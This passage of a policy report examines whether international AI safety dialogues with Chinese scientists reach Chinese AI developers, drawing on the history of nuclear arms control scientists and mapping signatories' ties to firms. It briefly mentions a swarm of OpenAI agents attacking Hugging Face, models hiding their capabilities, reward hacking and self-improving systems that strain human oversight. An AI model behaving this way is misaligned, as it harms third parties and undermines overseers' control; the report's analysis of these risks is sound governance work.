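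A charity such as the Safe AI Forum can publish demands that would embarrass a ministry, which probably explains why the dialogues produced red lines while Singapore produced research priorities. A government, however, can offer guests access to its market or a meeting with a minister. The Forum can offer only the standing of its guests, although this did get the scientists an audience with Chinese officials and chief executives.

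Universities also host meetings. In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, ran a workshop alongside Shanghai's World AI Conference with partners including the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI. It held two more workshops at a UN-linked summit in Geneva. Its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and an industry forum as attendees in Geneva, but mentions no Chinese company.

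### What reached Chinese companies

The table shows the known contact between these meetings and Chinese companies.

| Meeting | Type of host | Contact with Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Government | Alibaba and Tencent attended |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Charity | People from Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI and AsiaInfo signed; executives including Kai-Fu Lee heard a briefing |
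| Venice, September 2024 | Charity | Tang Jie of Zhipu signed |
| Singapore, April 2025 | Government | None among the contributors |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Charity, with Chinese institutes | People from StepFun and RealAI signed; unnamed executives heard a briefing |
| London, April 2026 | Charity and university | None named |
| Singapore, May 2026 | Government | Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei and RealAI contributed |

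The two dialogues in China had more company contact than the ones in Europe, probably because the executives work nearby. No one from DeepSeek or Moonshot is named as attending, though their people may have been among the unnamed executives in Shanghai. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that both companies took new safety steps in autumn 2026, so apparently they did not need to attend one of these meetings first.

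An executive briefing is the most direct of these contacts, because executives can give orders. It is also the easiest to forget, and no host appears to have gone back to the companies in Beijing or Shanghai to ask what they had changed. Singapore came closest to following up, but its second exchange was again about what scientists should study. The second Consensus contains no information on whether Alibaba had adopted worst-case testing since the first.

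Some of the traffic also runs from the companies to the host. The 2026 exchange produced a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It collects practices from developers, and several of its examples are Chinese:

- Alibaba Cloud's identity service for agents, which protects the credentials they use
- the isolated environments in which DeepSeek runs agents
- Huawei Cloud's advice on deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent
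- a guide by Tencent Cloud and the state institute CAICT, which tells users to give agents minimal permissions

These companies had already published this material, so the Singapore exchange did not cause them to publish it. Singapore gained a useful survey of industry practice, including practice at DeepSeek and Tencent, which had no contributors. If another Chinese developer adopts the same practices next year, the companion report may get credit that belongs to Alibaba.

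### Is convening worth the trouble?

Defenders of these meetings can point first to the access they provide. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in May 2024 and then had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. The Venice, Shanghai and London dialogues and Singapore's first exchange all took place during those two years. An American safety researcher could discuss loss of control with a Chinese counterpart in that period because a third party had organized a meeting.

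There is also some evidence of a shared vocabulary. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report in an essay on relations with the United States and warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Chinese foreign-policy advisers, at least, read and use the report, but the essay doesn't show whether product teams in Hangzhou do.

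A second example is weak evidence that ideas travel from conferences into policy. Tsinghua CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Tsinghua's security-studies centre sent a fellow to Singapore. A year later the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, called for a way for the Chinese and American governments to communicate about AI incidents, and in September 2026 they agreed to set one up. However, the American side proposed the alert system, and governments have been setting up crisis lines since the Cold War.

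Critics can say that the meetings give Beijing prestige while requiring little of it. The 2025 dialogue brought Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, to Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, and Premier Li Qiang opened China's flagship AI conference there on 26 July. Foreign governments have reason to dislike this, but it may improve company behaviour, because a Chinese executive runs less risk in supporting a cause that the premier has endorsed.

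A more serious objection is that the guests lack power. Neither Yao nor Xue Lan can delay a release of Qwen. A host could reach the companies more directly by inviting their heads of testing and asking each for a written account of what has changed since the last meeting. Companies might then stay away, which may be why no host seems to have tried this.

### How 2026 changed the hosts' position

Until May 2026, middle powers offered a scarce venue for discussing AI with China. That month Donald Trump visited China, and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks. They took place in September, and China's commerce ministry described them as part of the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two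 sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

There have been few results since then. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. When Trump met Xi Jinping at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he spoke against global AI rules, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Thorbecke counted one line about AI risks in the Chinese account of the meeting. The most concrete result was an agreement between the two leaders, described by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*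 (2026). This agreement requires nothing of a company that is about to publish a model's weights.

Bessent included pre-release checks of advanced systems in the American agenda, although China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention them. If Beijing agreed and wrote such checks into its rules, Chinese developers would have to comply, and the agreement would have a larger and faster effect than the scientists' dialogues could. It would also make the scientists' influence harder to detect, because they have asked for such checks since 2023.

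The official talks also leave out the companies. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher, who expects firms on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. Leaving them out matters for the alert system because the developer usually knows about an incident before its government does, as in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If DeepSeek had a similar accident and told nobody, Beijing would have nothing to report. Middle powers could still help, since shared incident reporting is among the 2026 Singapore priorities and the US and Chinese governments lack agreed criteria for what to report.

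Meanwhile, China has become a competing host. In July 2026 Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Russia, and describes them all as Global South countries. China plans to provide about 5,000 training places through forums such as ASEAN and the African Union. This offer matches governments' priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a UN dialogue the same summer, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

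WAICO is particularly awkward for Singapore because Singapore hoped to give its neighbours, including Indonesia and Malaysia, a common language. Chinese companies will probably also take more notice of an organisation that their own government leads. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems in his launch speech, but it is not yet clear whether WAICO will ask anything of developers.

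US pressure may make hosting Chinese scientists riskier. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) described a draft State Department letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong both to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, minerals and AI, and to competing initiatives. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. In August it was unclear when the department would send the letter or whether it would revise it first.

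The draft objects to membership, so a government could keep inviting Chinese scientists to a conference without breaking its terms. A cautious ministry might still decide that being seen with Alibaba's engineers is not worth a dispute with Washington, especially because in September three American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and three other Chinese firms of copying American models' output. The Safe AI Forum has no place in a coalition to lose, so such pressure would tend to shift the work from governments to charities, which can offer a Chinese company much less in return for changing what it does.

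## How scientists influenced nuclear arms control, and whether the case carries over

Scientists with no power to make policy have helped to restrain a dangerous technology before. From the late 1950s, American and Soviet scientists met privately to discuss nuclear weapons, sometimes with Chinese scientists, and their governments later signed treaties that contained some of the ideas. IDAIS appealed to this history in its Beijing statement. Historians still dispute how much the scientists contributed. The scientists also advised the governments that owned the weapons, an advantage that a Tsinghua dean lacks with Alibaba.

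### How experts gain influence

Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts whose knowledge decision-makers rely on. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defined it by four things that the members share:

1. Values. A common moral commitment gives them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs. They agree on what produces the problem, and therefore on which policies would lead to which results.
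3. Tests of validity. They agree on what counts as good evidence in their field.
4. A policy project. They apply their expertise to the same set of problems because they think people will be better off for it.

Many groups have only some of these traits. Economists share methods but not aims, so Haas does not count the whole profession as an epistemic community, though a school such as the Keynesians may qualify. In a dispute over whaling, he distinguishes whale biologists from the industry's managers and from environmental campaigners. If new findings undermined the biologists' causal beliefs, he would expect them to withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on.

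Scientists' influence begins when politicians face a new technical problem and don't know which policy they want, because they can't tell how each one would affect them. It often takes a crisis to make politicians notice this uncertainty and look for experts who can explain the problem and what each option would lead to. A minister who has never heard of chlorofluorocarbons has no opinion on banning them until a chemist explains what they do to the ozone layer. The chemist can also rule out some options. If experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

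Haas did not expect this to work every time. When experts disagree, politics tends to settle the question. Earlier research on American policy had also found that scientists' influence was slight and temporary at best. Leaders may also consult experts because they want support for a policy they have already chosen, someone to share the blame if it fails, or figures that justify waiting. Haas thought that even experts consulted for these reasons could move policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

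*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the theory had changed little in that time and that most research looked at single cases of groups of scientists. Researchers are more likely to write about a group that got its treaty than about one that was ignored, so the literature doesn't show how often such groups succeed.

### How an American theory reached Moscow

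The best-documented success concerns missile defence. American arms control experts came to believe, counterintuitively, that a country is less safe if it can shoot down incoming missiles. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and each needs 50 to get through in order to deter an attack. If one builds a shield that stops 60 per cent, only 40 of the other's missiles would get through, so the other builds 25 more. The first country then improves its shield, and the second builds more missiles. After a great deal of spending neither is any safer, so both would do better not to build shields at all.

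Nobody could check this theory against experience, because there had never been a war between two nuclear powers. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that experts mattered so much because leaders had to base their expectations of nuclear war on models and abstract reasoning. Leaders today are in a similar position with loss of control over AI, which they know mostly from theory and small-scale tests.

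Adler traced the idea from the American strategists and scientists who developed it to the US government, which chose it as the basis for negotiations, and then to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two governments wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The American experts were a coalition of factions, held together partly by common opponents, so an epistemic community may need less unity than Haas's definition suggests.

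The nuclear arms control scientists also came from one country, and they persuaded the US government before anyone persuaded the Soviet government. If AI follows the same pattern, agreement between Yao and Bengio matters less than what Yao and his colleagues can persuade someone in China to adopt.

### Pugwash and the Soviet leadership

The idea spread partly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded in Britain. Scientists from both blocs attended, in principle as individuals, but many had connections to their governments. Jerome Wiesner of MIT took part before he became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Some American delegates stayed in close contact with the White House because it made their Soviet colleagues take them more seriously (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019,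 *Article Review Forum No. 852*). At other times the State Department restricted what the American delegates could do.

The Soviet delegates did not initially accept the American theory of missile defence, and according to Evangelista and colleagues, the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The Harvard scientist Paul Doty led a second set of talks through the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who advised several American administrations, credited Doty's group with helping to convince the Soviets that offence and defence were connected. Until then, according to Wang (2019) in *Controlled Exchanges*, the Soviets had wanted to limit only offensive weapons. Doty also led a small group that informally advised Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the treaty. Doty could therefore discuss the same theory with both Soviet scientists and the American negotiator.

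The Soviet scientists still had to make the case at home, and even the well-connected ones had to keep earning their access. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws partly on Soviet archives, follows these networks from the Khrushchev years into the 1990s. One of its sources is a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, tried to justify continued government support.

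Access did not always produce influence. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that the network had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, the network's members were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them implemented. This was probably because an adviser in the old system had to convince only a few people, who could then impose the decision on everyone else. Once power was more widely spread, advisers had a larger audience, but more people were in a position to object.

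American scientists lost access in a simpler way. President Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and in 1958 he accepted its advice to pursue a test ban. Many of the committee's scientists later opposed President Nixon's missile defence plans, and he dissolved it in 1973, ending their official role in the White House.

### Did the leaders need persuading?

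A sceptic would say that leaders make the choices they would have made anyway and use scientists to explain them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left only underground tests legal, fits this view fairly well. In 1958 American, Soviet and British scientists agreed in Geneva on how to police a ban, but new test data soon exposed loopholes. Panofsky, who led the American side in further technical talks in 1959, noticed that when the scientists disagreed, each side's technical opinion matched its government's interests, with the Soviets always expecting verification to be easier than the Americans did.

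By 1960 Eisenhower's advisers were telling him that the decision on a test ban would have to be purely political. Wang notes that historians generally credit the 1963 treaty to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But scientists had worked out much of the monitoring, and Panofsky thought that the treaty's ban on tests in space relied heavily on the 1959 talks. Kennedy could also dismiss some of the opponents' fears about cheating, because people he trusted had studied the problem. So although Kennedy wanted a treaty for other reasons, the scientists probably made it easier for him to sign one.

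Historians disagree in the same way about the 1980s. Many observers think the activists' influence was negligible and the Reagan administration deserves the credit for ending the Cold War, a view that Evangelista wrote his book to challenge. Abrams (2001) reviewed the book in *Unarmed Forces* and called the belief in Reagan's hard line a conservative mythology. The archives don't settle the matter. Evangelista said they contained less than one might hope, according to notes from an interview before the book appeared (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). He also said that two prominent Soviet figures, Georgy Arbatov and Eduard Shevardnadze, had stressed the importance of Olof Palme, who was a Swedish prime minister, not a scientist.

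Missile defence offers stronger evidence of scientists' influence than the test ban does. Soviet leaders dropped their earlier position on missile defence and adopted one that American experts had been urging on their Soviet colleagues. The leaders' own reasons explain most of what happened with the test ban.

### China's weapons scientists

Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash under close supervision. The historian Gordon Barrett found in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* that between 1957 and 1964 senior Communist Party officials helped to choose the delegates, shape their message and set their objectives, which included winning over foreign scientists. Russell's appeal to the geologist Li Siguang prompted discussions that reached Premier Zhou Enlai's office. According to a review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, officials drafted replies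 in Li's name, but Li took no part in the discussions and no reply was sent. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan had more freedom at the conferences and used it to make contacts. A Chinese scientist's name on an international document could therefore reflect anything from personal conviction to an instruction from the foreign ministry, and the same uncertainty applies to the AI statements.

A closer precedent began in May 1988, when Panofsky was in Beijing to advise on a particle collider. He also chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and wanted to start a dialogue with Chinese weapons scientists. On 23 May, accompanied only by an American student who took notes, he met about thirty Chinese participants, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist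 who had known Zhu since the 1940s, arranged a lunch for Zhu and Panofsky, and Zhu promised to do his best.

Wang pieced together the Chinese side of the talks from later Chinese memoirs. Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces, before the talks could begin. When the two groups met formally that October, the Chinese scientists reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. In 1991 they became the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, which Zhu chaired and whose members were all government employees.

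Zhu, who had organised China's bomb programme, seems to have changed his views, or at least become willing to express them. At a meeting in California in 1991, he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. He also helped establish arms control physics as a field in China and began training students in it. China then had a group of specialists whose careers depended on the subject.

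The scientists clearly had influence, and one of the first things they used it for was to get more bombs tested while China still could. In 1986, before the talks began, they persuaded the government to speed up its underground tests because they expected the United States to propose a complete ban. They persuaded it to do so again in 1992. China announced a moratorium on 29 July 1996, hours after the last test in the series, and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that year. Eric Arnett, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy.

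It is much less certain that the talks led China to sign. Richard Garwin, who served longest on the American committee, listed the signature among the talks' achievements. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts for large engineering works. Both men had spent years on these meetings and had reason to think well of them. He Zuoxiu, the Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky over such explosions, changed his mind, but said that pollution, rather than Panofsky, had convinced him.

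China may have suspended its nuclear tests for many other reasons. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, it did so partly to increase confidence that it would sign the treaty and partly to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion piece, lists international pressure, Japan's partial suspension of aid, and a technical advance that would make further tests unnecessary. The piece only speculates about the technical advance, but China accelerated its tests and ended them just before signing, which suggests that it waited until it had the data it needed.

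Wang concludes that the impact of the talks is hard to gauge because the Chinese archives are closed. The available evidence best supports a modest claim that the scientists gave China the expertise to join the negotiations and affected when it was ready to stop testing. Nobody can say whether China would have stayed out of the treaty without them.

### What carries over to AI

Chinese AI scientists have some of the advantages that helped the nuclear scientists. One of those advantages was that leaders needed the scientists' advice. Eisenhower could not judge whether monitors would detect a secret nuclear test. The head of an AI company already employs researchers who know its model far better than any professor does. A Tsinghua dean, for example, has little to teach Alibaba's engineers about Qwen. Outside scientists have more to offer on subjects a software company doesn't know well, such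 as virology, or on how to test whether a model is hiding what it can do. Government officials probably need their advice more than companies do.

A shock would help Chinese scientists influence AI companies. The most obvious one so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Chinese executives can dismiss an American company's accident as someone else's problem. A serious incident with a Chinese model would better test whether companies turn to these scientists when they are frightened.

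The signatories clearly meet two of Haas's four criteria, shared values and a common policy project. They also share the broad causal belief that sufficiently capable systems could escape human control, though a joint statement can hide large differences over how likely this is. Adler's coalition of factions suggests that this much agreement is enough. The signatories are weakest on shared tests of validity. The Geneva scientists could learn from new measurements that their monitoring scheme had a gap. AI researchers have no comparably accepted way to show that a model is safe, and the Venice signatories themselves called current testing coarse-grained, so scientists often can't prove a company wrong when it insists that its model is harmless.

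The comparison with nuclear arms control is also weaker because the scientists hold different positions. Zhu was a scientist who also headed the programme under discussion. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have great prestige, but neither runs a company that trains frontier models. Xue Lan advises the State Council, which is closer to the nuclear case if today's regulators listen to him. The nearest equivalents to Zhu are senior company scientists such as Tang Jie of Z.ai, and few of them have signed the safety statements.

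The nuclear scientists also had the most influence when their advice suited the interests of the people they advised. Panofsky told his Chinese audience that the ABM Treaty was especially good for China, because China's small arsenal would stay credible if nobody built large defences. Some requests to AI developers are similarly easy to accept. Testing a model for biological risks before release costs little and may reassure foreign customers. Spending a third of the research budget on safety is harder to accept. Companies will presumably adopt the easier requests first, and they might have done so without any scientist asking.

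### Companies own the models

The largest difference is that the Chinese state owned the nuclear weapons, employed the scientists and gave the orders, so the tests stopped once Beijing decided to stop them. AI scientists who want the same result from companies have to persuade six of them, and the number is growing. A single refusal can defeat the effort, because if five developers keep a dangerous model private and the sixth publishes its weights, anyone can have the capability. Their position looks more like that of Soviet scientists after 1989, when it was easier to speak but harder to get anything done, than in the early 1980s.

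Competition also makes the nuclear case harder to apply to AI companies. The United States could accept limits on its missile defences because the Soviet Union accepted them too. A company that delays a release on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. An executive could agree fully with the Beijing red lines and still decide that her company can't afford to go first. A legal compact of the kind the London signatories wanted would remove that reason for holding back, because it would bind her rivals too.

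China's government could impose such a rule on all its companies at once, and the nuclear precedent applies better to that route, though it involves more steps than Zhu's group faced. The scientists have to persuade officials, the officials have to write a rule that contains what the scientists asked for, and the companies have to follow it in substance. If each step had a 50% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, all three would succeed one time in eight.

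The prospect of a ban can also speed up the activity it is meant to stop. In the 1990s, China's weapons scientists expected a test ban and helped their government finish its testing first. An AI developer that expects strict rules on open-weight models has a similar reason to publish its weights before the rules can stop it.

### Evidence for and against the theory

A reversal would be the best evidence that the scientists matter, as it was with missile defence. Suppose Heron's managers have argued for years that filtering biology papers out of the training data is pointless. After several meetings with the signatories, they change their minds and filter the papers, even though the model then does worse on science questions. They repeat the scientists' argument in an internal memo. That would be hard to explain as public relations, especially if no law required the change and no customer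 had asked for it.

Haas and his colleagues compared countries with and without active experts, and they also compared the same decision-makers over time. For Chinese AI companies, the second comparison means following what the same executives say and do over several years. Lasting positions would also be evidence of influence. If a signatory gained the authority to hold back a model, and the post kept that authority under the next chief executive, this would be the institutional foothold that Haas describes.

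The theory would be in doubt if companies consulted the scientists only after making their decisions, or followed their advice only when it required no sacrifice. It would also be in doubt if, after a serious accident, executives turned to their own engineers and lawyers without calling any of the signatories.

Some of this evidence may take decades to appear. Hu Side, one of Zhu's colleagues, described the nightly reports of 1988 in a 2012 article. Before then, an outsider could hardly have known how closely Zhu directed the talks. The lack of a memo from Alibaba or DeepSeek in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the scientists have no influence. Costly changes in what companies test and release are easier to observe, and some should already be visible if the scientists have a large influence.

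## Personal and advisory ties between signatories and companies

Among the signatories, Tang Jie comes closest to combining scientific standing with authority over a programme, as Zhu Guangya did. Tang founded Z.ai and is a professor at Tsinghua. Most other signatories have looser ties to the companies, as research partners, former teachers or fellow speakers at conferences.

### Grading the ties

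A signatory can have five kinds of tie to a company, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Founder or executive. The signatory helps to run the company and may be able to hold back a model.
2. Board member or paid adviser. The signatory sees plans early and can ask managers to explain them, but doesn't give engineers orders.
3. Joint laboratory. The signatory's institute and the company share staff, data or computing power.
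4. Co-author. The signatory worked with the company's researchers on a particular project.
5. Former teacher. The signatory, or a programme the signatory runs, taught someone who now has a senior post.

Ordinary acquaintance, such as speaking at the same event, ranks below all of these.

| Developer | Tie to signatories | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Founder Tang Jie and chief executive Zhang Peng both signed IDAIS statements | Founder and executive |
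| ByteDance | Head of research Li Hang signed in Beijing; a joint laboratory and a joint paper with Zhang Ya-Qin's institute | Executive, joint laboratory, co-author |
| Tencent | Chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu studied in Andrew Yao's programme at Tsinghua | Former teacher |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin attended a summit that Tang Jie convened | Acquaintance |
| Alibaba | Lin Junyang attended the same summit | Acquaintance |
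| DeepSeek | Missed the summit | Ungraded |

The figures in the last three rows are minimums. A signatory may have supervised a DeepSeek engineer's thesis or advised Moonshot privately, and neither would appear on a list of signatories or conference guests. Paid advisory posts are especially hard to trace because companies often don't have to disclose them.

### Z.ai and Tang Jie

Two of Z.ai's leaders had signed the scientists' requests, so nobody else had to bring them to the company. *AI Safety in China #13*, a spring 2024 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, noted that neither Zhang Peng nor Li Hang had previously expressed major concerns about frontier risks. The dialogue may therefore have changed their minds.

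Tang set out his views on safety in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, which 36Kr reproduced in full in *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie sends internal letter", 2026). He announced a two-year investment plan with four "engines": AI that can work on a single task for months, large groups of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety governance, which he most wanted to stress. He wrote that Z.ai builds ethics, social norms and Chinese law into a model's values rather than relying on patches added afterwards. He also promised resources on the order of ten billion for mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's decisions from its internal workings.

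Tang didn't specify a currency. If he meant yuan, the sum is about six times the annualised revenue of Z.ai's model platform, which 36Kr put at 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026. The company would probably need to raise the money from investors. Outsiders could check whether Z.ai kept the promise if its accounts listed interpretability spending separately.

Tang's plan in the same letter is hard to reconcile with the red lines. He wants models to produce their own training data, learn by competing with each other, and rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that progress no longer depends on how fast human engineers can work. The Beijing text, which Zhang Peng signed, rules out self-improvement unless people explicitly approve and assist. A sandbox that engineers set up and supervise might meet that condition, but the engineers will understand less of what they are approving as the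 plan succeeds.

Two months later Tang described a small working version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves. *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (Lü, 2026) reports his account of an agent running on GLM-5.3 that did most of the work of deploying a new model on Chinese chips. The job took two weeks and more than tripled the model's throughput, and each task the agent finished could help train its successor. Tang thought full recursive self-improvement was still far off. By November he was calling it a critical path to human-level AI and warning that it created new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Thorbecke quotes him as saying that it will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

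Tang's concern may well be sincere, but little suggests that he got it from the dialogues. He did not mention IDAIS, red lines or safety cases in the July letter. He took his argument about superintelligence from a Google DeepMind report, and OpenAI popularised "superalignment", his word for keeping such systems under control. These borrowings suggest that he reads what American AI companies publish at least as closely as the statements he and Zhang Peng signed.

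Tang also disagrees with the other signatories about openness. He wrote that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising technology in the open, and he offered GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download it and use it commercially. The London signatories wanted only validated users to have the most dangerous biological capabilities. Tang also had a business reason for his position. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Beijing was then considering whether to restrict overseas access to China's best open models.

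### ByteDance and the two Zhangs

On 11 October 2024, a month after the Venice dialogue, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, AIR, opened SIA Lab, a joint laboratory with ByteDance. According to ByteDance (2024), the laboratory would develop more general and scalable language models and turn them into industrial applications. Its stated aims did not include safety, although ByteDance lists safety among the research areas of Seed, the team that builds its models. At the opening, Zhang said that his researchers would explore new technology while ByteDance contributed data, computing power and engineering.

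Five months later, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published *DAPO*, which describes a system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the correct answers. They used it to train a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which then scored 50 points on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhang and three others from his institute supervised the project with four people from ByteDance. The project's leader, Yu Qiying, belonged to the institute, ByteDance and the joint laboratory at the same time.

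This is a documented case of a signatory's institute and a company developing a method together, but the method makes models more capable. Yu and colleagues cite six works on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what people wanted, and on related problems. But engineers have to prevent reward hacking anyway to make a model good at mathematics. The laboratory could develop a test for biological risk in the same way if either partner asked for one.

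The partnership may also make Zhang more cautious about publicly criticising ByteDance's releases, because the researchers he oversees as dean use the company's data and computers.

Zhang also worked at Baidu for years, and Zhang HongJiang of BAAI used to run the software company Kingsoft. In September 2026, Zhang HongJiang was an investment partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). In that article, he argued for putting more effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure, and less into making them more capable. Baidu and Kingsoft are not among the six main developers, so these careers give the two men credibility with executives but no authority over model releases. An investor can make safety testing a condition of funding, but has much less leverage after providing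 the money.

Both men signed statements asking for one-third of AI research spending to go to safety, but in speeches they have asked for less. About two weeks after the Beijing dialogue, a Chinese media platform published a discussion in which Zhang HongJiang supported at least 10 or 15 per cent. By comparison, he said, makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95 per cent of their research budgets on safety. That July, Zhang Ya-Qin asked for 10 per cent at a forum in Shanghai (Concordia AI, 2024). Perhaps people who have run technology companies think this is the most they can get. An executive who heard them speak had little reason to take the one-third figure literally.

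### Tencent, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Tencent is linked to Andrew Yao through its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who studied in the Yao Class at Tsinghua before his doctorate at Princeton (Caixin Global, 2026). Singer and colleagues call the class, an undergraduate programme named after Andrew Yao and housed in his institute, a feeder for some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yao Shunyu joined OpenAI in 2024, and Tencent announced his appointment in December 2025. He reports directly to the company's president, Martin Lau, according to Yu (2026), a profile on a Shenzhen news site.

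Yao Shunyu, a graduate of Andrew Yao's programme, therefore has regular access to the head of one of the six developers. The tie is still weak, because he had already left Tsinghua when IDAIS first met in 2023, and an undergraduate computer science course does not train students in catastrophic risk. In autumn 2026 Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, which included independent tests for frontier risks. If Yao Shunyu played a part in that, he more likely got the idea from his time at OpenAI, which routinely publishes such documents, than from Tsinghua.

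For Moonshot and Alibaba, the contact is a single event, the AGI-Next summit, which Tang Jie convened on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, took part in a panel with Tang, and Yao Shunyu joined remotely. The investment platform Longport also lists Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as a participant and says a Tsinghua laboratory initiated the summit. Nobody from DeepSeek attended because they were busy with a new model, according to ChinaTalk.

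Tang, a signatory, had assembled leading technical people from four of the six developers. None of the first four IDAIS signatory lists comes close to that. He could do it because he is a leading technical figure at a developer himself. Longport's summary is mostly about research strategy, such as whether Chinese companies dare to spend money on ideas that may fail. But if Tang wanted his competitors to agree on a common test for self-replication, he would be better placed to propose it than any professor without a company.

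### University alignment groups

Scientists can also influence companies by publishing methods that engineers want to use. Yang Yaodong, who signed in Beijing and Venice, heads a research group at Peking University that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His group is known for safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In safe RLHF, people judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, and developers then train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua produced SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on safety in Chinese and English. Huang is not on the first four IDAIS lists.

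A company can adopt either without meeting the scientists. A company that did adopt one would probably cite the paper in its model's technical report, so outsiders can look for such cases model by model. An absence of citations would be weaker evidence, because companies have their own alignment researchers. In March 2024, for example, a Tencent team published its own method for making models more helpful and less harmful, which Concordia AI listed in its newsletter.

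Adopting these methods would also fall well short of what the signatories asked for. Safe RLHF can teach a model to refuse a question about culturing a pathogen, but if the model's weights are open, others can still recover the knowledge. Yang took part in a July 2024 panel that agreed existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe. He was especially worried about models that copy or improve themselves.

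### Concordia AI as a go-between

Concordia AI has more kinds of contact with both signatories and companies than any single signatory except Tang. Its people have signed an IDAIS statement, helped to draft the international texts and written a risk framework with Z.ai staff. They could therefore carry an idea from a scientists' dialogue into a company document themselves. This is one of the few routes that outsiders can trace, because the same people put their names to both.

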